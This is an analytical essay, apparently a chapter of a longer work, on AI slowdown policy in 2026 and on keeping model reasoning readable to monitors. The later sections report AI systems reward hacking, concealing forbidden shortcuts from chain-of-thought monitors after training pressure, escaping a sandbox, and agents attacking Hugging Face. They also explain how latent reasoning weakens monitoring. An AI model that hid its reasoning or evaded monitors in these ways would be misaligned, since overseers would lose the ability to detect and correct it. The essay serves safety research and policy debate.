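Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports both export controls and talks on safety, and welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The two aims may conflict, since China has less reason to join a slowdown if it expects the United States to use the slowdown to keep China behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the large advantage that Amodei wants.

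Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not specify which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and engineers also affect a country's power. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

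The answers to these questions affect how long companies could safely wait. If a small Chinese lead would be harmless, American developers could delay for longer than their current lead. If even a brief Chinese lead would be decisive, they would have to end the slowdown well before China caught up, because nobody can measure the gap exactly.

The limit also assumes that Chinese developers can keep up their speed without new American models to learn from or steal. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called *distillation*. The more Chinese companies rely on this, the more a slower American frontier would slow them too. They might still have caught up by then, and no Chinese developer had joined the calls for a slowdown. An incident hotline could help convince both sides of the danger if it carries news of serious accidents, but it can't verify that anyone has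 slowed down.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

On the night Amodei's September essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that the call for a slowdown was an election ploy or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

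Anthropic slowed down after the November elections. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. It would use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

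Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This wait is a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

If a company finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research about 15% of the time, and a 60-day wait keeps it out about two-thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, the company would almost always be doing this research with the previous model. Even the longest wait would slow research but not stop it, because the company could still use the older model throughout.

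A company has a good reason to propose a longer wait for everyone than it adopts alone, since it won't fall behind if all its rivals wait too. But a company can also advocate strict rules that it expects never to face.

The delays up to early December were narrower than the word "slowdown" suggests:

| Developer and date | What it delayed | Known length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Frontier training | None announced in advance | More safety work after a model escaped its sandbox |
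| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of model weights; alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A first limit on recursive self-improvement |

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling AI. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had Gemini 4 on the market. OpenAI's August pause therefore did not prevent new releases that autumn, although it may have delayed them. Anthropic's delay will hurt it mainly by making its next model late, perhaps later than a rival's.

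Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Better security could help preserve the lead over China, because China could erase much of it by stealing the weights.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Neither had evidence, but embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to publish when Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining and what it used its computers for instead.

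Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards around the same kind of model, not for a different kind of AI. As with Mythos Preview, this helps explain why Anthropic could name a date. But alignment is less predictable than security, and Amodei did not publish a test that the model must pass before pretraining begins. Without one, outsiders will know in January whether Anthropic waited, but not whether it met its standard.

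This decision can be consistent with his earlier view of unilateral delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it wanted. A company can believe this about a long pause and still accept a short one, because six weeks uses up part of a lead of a few months, while an indefinite pause would lose all of it.

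### OpenAI proposes a ceiling

OpenAI responded the same day by proposing limits on capability rather than a matching delay. Its staff had debated in October how to define such a limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted Altman as adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and people's own abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men want AI companies to agree on the limits and require safeguards before each step up.

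This would be a conditional delay with no fixed length. A developer would stop at the ceiling until it had the safeguards for the next step. The condition resembles the one in Anthropic's original scaling policy, except that rivals would share the ceiling. If safety research went badly, the delay could last much longer than six weeks.

It is hard to say where the ceiling is because AI can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, and a single score would hide such differences. Cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Developers that disagree about how capable their models are could each think they were below the ceiling. A rule stated in days is easier to check, although someone still has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and start the count of days.

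A ceiling also requires nothing of a company until its models reach it. Altman's proposal is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a delay that has already begun, even though it could eventually require more of companies. If companies agree on the ceiling among themselves, they face the antitrust problem again.

The government could avoid both that problem and the wait for an industry agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could require its companies to pace development now, with little preparation, though more preparation would make the policy more effective and less costly. The group proposes starting with the simplest measure, a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of frontier models. The ban would cover models that companies use only internally, because a developer could otherwise stop releasing models and continue to race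 in private.

### Too little, or too convenient

Some critics think Anthropic is still moving much too fast. Amodei defends its position near the front with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a safety practice and rivals copy it to attract employees and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that leading the race also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", and that getting others to race toward that standard doesn't justify encouraging them to race toward superintelligence too. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker from there.

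The events of 2026 give Amodei's theory some support. On the day Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying, so a better test will be whether rivals copy the six-week postponement.

Amodei rejects calls for a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. As with its earlier promises, Anthropic would decide for itself when that condition had been met.

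Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, offered illustrative numbers for this reasoning. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic quits, the chance is 60%, so quitting makes things worse. But the same numbers can justify a delay short of quitting. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a delay cuts its chance of finishing first to 40%, the delay breaks even if it raises the chance that Anthropic's own AI turns out well from 80% to 85%. The result depends on the assumed gap between Anthropic and its rivals, and each company has an incentive to believe that it is more careful than the others.

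Some critics suspect that Anthropic proposed the slowdown for its own advantage, because it was ahead at the time and the leader keeps its lead if every company slows down equally. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that the plan would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that Amodei's concern did not stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November, less than two weeks before announcing the delay. Karpf thinks that companies should not design their own regulation, and that the government should do more to hold them liable for harm.

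Part of Karpf's criticism fits Amodei's later proposals less well. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is doing too little, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points.

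The training delay is also a partial answer to Sacks, because a slowdown can protect the leader if it applies to every company but helps rivals if only the leader slows down. OpenAI had paused training almost four weeks before he made his dare, and Anthropic's delay came after the election he suspected the company of trying to influence. Six weeks may still be a small sacrifice for a company that hopes to shape the rules. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival releases a better model, the delay will be much harder to explain as a bid for advantage.

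## Keeping AI reasoning readable when a faster design may exist

The training delays of 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to improve safeguards around the kind of model they already had. AI developers also face a choice between two designs. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A model could instead pass along its intermediate results as lists of numbers, which may be faster, but nobody can read those numbers directly.

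In most of the earlier cases, the riskier route worked first and the safer one was unfinished. With AI reasoning, the safer, readable route is already established, so a developer delays by not switching to a faster, unreadable design. Lock-in, which kept utilities buying light-water reactors, therefore favors readable reasoning, at least until an unreadable design clearly performs better.

### Why models write their reasoning down

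A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It produces each token by passing numbers up through a stack of layers, each of which does part of the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the text that the model writes. Any long calculation therefore has to pass through this text, called the *chain of thought*.

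Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that must happen in order. The model needs ten passes through its layers, so it has to write at least nine tokens before its answer. If it could run through its layers twice before writing each token, it would need only four, and if it could run through them ten times, it would not have to write any reasoning.

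Running through the same layers repeatedly is called *recurrent depth*. It is one form of *latent reasoning*, in which a model reasons without writing. Another form feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes a step of this kind with two equations, which in simplified form are

h(t) = F(x, e(1), …, e(t)) and e(t+1) = g(h(t)).

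Here x is the question, F is the model, and h(t) is the list of numbers, or *vector*, that the model computes at step t. The function g turns that vector into the next input, e(t+1), or passes it on unchanged. A model that reasons in text instead chooses one token and uses it as the next input.

A vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model could not use all of that capacity, but if it used 1%, one vector would carry as much as about 40 tokens. A vector can also represent several approaches to a problem at once, with more weight on the most promising, whereas a model that writes "try factoring" has named only one.

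### What the 2025 paper asked developers to do

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" was written by 41 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It describes readable reasoning as an unusual opportunity for safety, because an automated monitor can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious actions for blocking or review. Models that exploited flaws in their training had often openly written in their reasoning that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In the chemical engineers' terms, monitoring is a safeguard that does not remove the hazard, and developers can use it only if the design keeps the model's reasoning readable.

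Korbak and colleagues warned of several ways developers could lose readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might let its written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers might also train the reasoning itself to look good, or adopt latent reasoning, with which a model might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

The paper asked frontier developers to do three things:

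- develop tests of how well a monitor can understand a model's reasoning
- publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models
- take the results into account when deciding what to train and release

A developer might, for example, consider whether to use an architecture whose reasoning people can't read, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. If a model became harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

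None of this is a promise to wait. The authors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might rule out better safety methods. The European Union has since made the reporting more formal. Under its code of practice, developers file such evaluations with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

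### What latent reasoning can do so far

The best-known early attempt was Coconut, introduced in 2024 by researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego. They started with written reasoning and gradually replaced parts of it with vectors during training. Later methods have improved quickly. In June, *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) reported 12.9% higher accuracy than two strong earlier latent methods, with reasoning 34.5% shorter. In October, *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reported 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning on arithmetic tests, in a quarter of the time.

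Whether this is a good trade depends on the task. Suppose written reasoning gets each step right 99% of the time, and latent reasoning gets 97% as many right, or about 96%. On a task with 20 independent steps, written reasoning succeeds 82% of the time and latent reasoning only 44%. But the faster model can make four attempts in the same time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. Latent reasoning would therefore be most attractive for work that is easy to check, such as code with good tests.

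These results are still far from the work that frontier models do. Latent methods typically use only about ten latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). A frontier model can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and each token gives it another pass through its layers. Ten latent steps allow only ten passes, though the vectors they produce may hold a lot of information.

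Latent reasoning is also harder to teach, because people can't write out the correct vectors for a model to learn from the way they can write out examples of good reasoning. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) notes that researchers have no generally accepted way to train latent reasoning models. Written reasoning can also become more efficient. *MUX* (2026) cites studies in which researchers removed or compressed many of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy.

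Latent reasoning may be at least partly readable. The October method includes a decoder that turns each vector back into text, and *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* tries to build a model that explains its own latent steps. If such translations were reliable, developers might get most of the speed without giving up monitoring. But a translation can read well and still omit the part that matters for safety, even when the method scores well on arithmetic.

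### OpenAI's use of recurrent depth

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. It said the technique improved performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the technique also reduces the computing power needed for each request, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models. A developer that avoids the technique may therefore have higher costs than one that uses it.

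Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another author of the paper, replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If GPT-4 were the 100-layer model in the example and had to write nine tokens, Astra would have to write at least four. It could do more without writing, but it would still depend on text for long problems.

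This reassured several critics about Astra itself. Kahn reports that others mainly feared OpenAI would make the technique normal, and that rivals would copy and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but said the risk of a slippery slope to many more loops "seems super bad".

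In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate that the model's alignment carries over to new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a detailed review of the system card on LessWrong, argues that this commitment is vague and that OpenAI should name the limit. Without a stated limit, rivals cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

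### Training on the reasoning by accident

A readable chain of thought is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. If developers penalize a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, it may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Leading developers therefore try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning.

In October 2026, Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalize written reasoning.

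OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic reported a similar accident in one of its risk reports, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*.

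Three leading developers have accidentally broken the rule against training on a model's reasoning, though all of them had reason to follow it. Each accident became public because the company disclosed it. If developers agreed not to train on reasoning, evaluators would need to see training records to tell an honest mistake from cheating.

Less is known about the other developers. Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI are not known to have promised to keep their models' reasoning readable, though staff at Meta and Amazon helped write the 2025 paper. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models that show their full chain of thought. This lets outsiders monitor those models but does not commit either company to using the same design in future models.

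### Readable designs are becoming less readable

Avoiding latent reasoning may not be enough to keep models readable, though the outlook in December 2025 was fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests in which a monitor tried to identify behavior such as cheating or bias. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only a model's actions and answers. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.

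In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. OpenAI saw this as another reason for optimism because a model with little control over its reasoning probably cannot hide much in it.

Astra largely removed that reassurance. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, according to its system card. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra could also solve much harder math problems than earlier OpenAI models without writing any reasoning, according to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though some of the problems may have been in its training data. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

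OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline in monitorability mainly to the general increase in models' intelligence, not to recurrent depth. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without writing out their reasoning when pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that intelligence explains much of the decline but argues that the drop was too large for the existing trend to explain, so something else must have changed. This is consistent with the November findings, in which intelligence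 is not the only cause.

OpenAI staff disagree about how much effort the chain of thought deserves. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety, and that coordinating everyone around it would be a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a method will probably fail eventually, that is no reason to break it early, while it is useful and nothing can replace it. Achiam may be right about the long term, but Shavit has the better argument about the choice developers face now, provided that they give up little by keeping reasoning readable.

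Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The reward does not depend on whether a monitor approves of the reasoning, so it avoids the pressure that caused trouble in Google's accident. The extra stage made the reasoning of three test models easier to monitor after the researchers had deliberately made it less readable. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

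### A real sacrifice, or a technology that does not pay yet?

For most of the period since Coconut was published, developers probably gave up little by having their models reason in text. The published latent methods use few steps, are hard to train, and are less accurate than written reasoning on the tests where researchers compare the two. A company would have had good commercial reasons to avoid them even if it cared nothing about monitoring, so the widespread use of readable reasoning is weak evidence of restraint.

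Recurrent depth is a better test because OpenAI found it useful enough to put into a frontier model. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If more loops would have made Astra cheaper or more capable, OpenAI gave up those gains. But models with many loops may also be hard to train, in which case OpenAI may have stopped adding loops when they no longer helped. Internal results from before the decision could show which explanation is right, but the company has not published any.

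OpenAI has measured the tradeoff between readability and efficiency in a different way, by comparing large models that reasoned briefly with smaller ones that reasoned for longer. The smaller models could reach similar capability and were easier to monitor, but they needed more computing power to answer each question. OpenAI calls this extra computing a *monitorability tax* and suggests that companies may have to accept it to release powerful models safely. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and did not consider how long users had to wait.

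A developer has its own reasons to accept a somewhat slower design to keep its model's reasoning readable. It needs to know when its model is cheating or damaging its systems, and customers may not trust an agent that nobody can supervise. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued that agreeing on shared limits should be in everyone's interest, because nobody wants extremely capable models that can do serious harm undetected. If other developers feel the same way, the choice of design is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

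In a stag hunt, false beliefs about rivals can start a race. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Rivals that wrongly believed OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning might have abandoned it too. They could not check, because companies keep their architectures secret and the first public information about Astra's architecture came from an anonymous source.

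Evaluators inside the companies could settle such doubts. They could count how many times a model runs through its layers before it writes a token and report only whether the number is below an agreed maximum. This would also partly address another of Achiam's concerns, that publishing technical methods helps others build more capable models.

No such maximum exists. After the Astra report, several researchers called for a common standard, including Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and had by then joined OpenAI. He hoped frontier developers would jointly commit to never training an unmonitorable model. An agreement between companies to avoid a more efficient design could raise the same antitrust problem as an agreement to slow down, so governments may have to set the standard.

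### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, has proposed a much bigger change. Leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose replacing agents with "Scientist AI", which would be designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would account for how uncertain the theories were.

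Scientist AI would be a safer route in the full sense, because it is meant to remove the hazard of a machine with its own goals rather than help people watch for it. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it with about $30 million from donors. DuPont spent more than twice as much on its first search for CFC substitutes, even before adjusting for inflation.

No leading company is known to have held back an agent while it waited for Scientist AI. Waiting would require a company to stop selling systems that do work for customers until it had one that only answers questions and has no delivery date. Utilities faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when Weinberg and his colleagues offered them inherently safe reactors that nobody had built.

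Critics can also question how much safer a Scientist AI would be. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answer, and the two together would behave much like an agent. The AI's safety would then depend on who was using it and what safeguards surrounded it.

Under Bengio's proposal, a Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high. Companies would find this much easier to accept than waiting, since they could keep selling agents and add the guardrail when it was ready. The guardrail would also be useful if agents' written reasoning became unreadable, because it could judge proposed actions without reading that reasoning. But the agent would still be in use, and the guardrail would be another safeguard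 that has to work every time.
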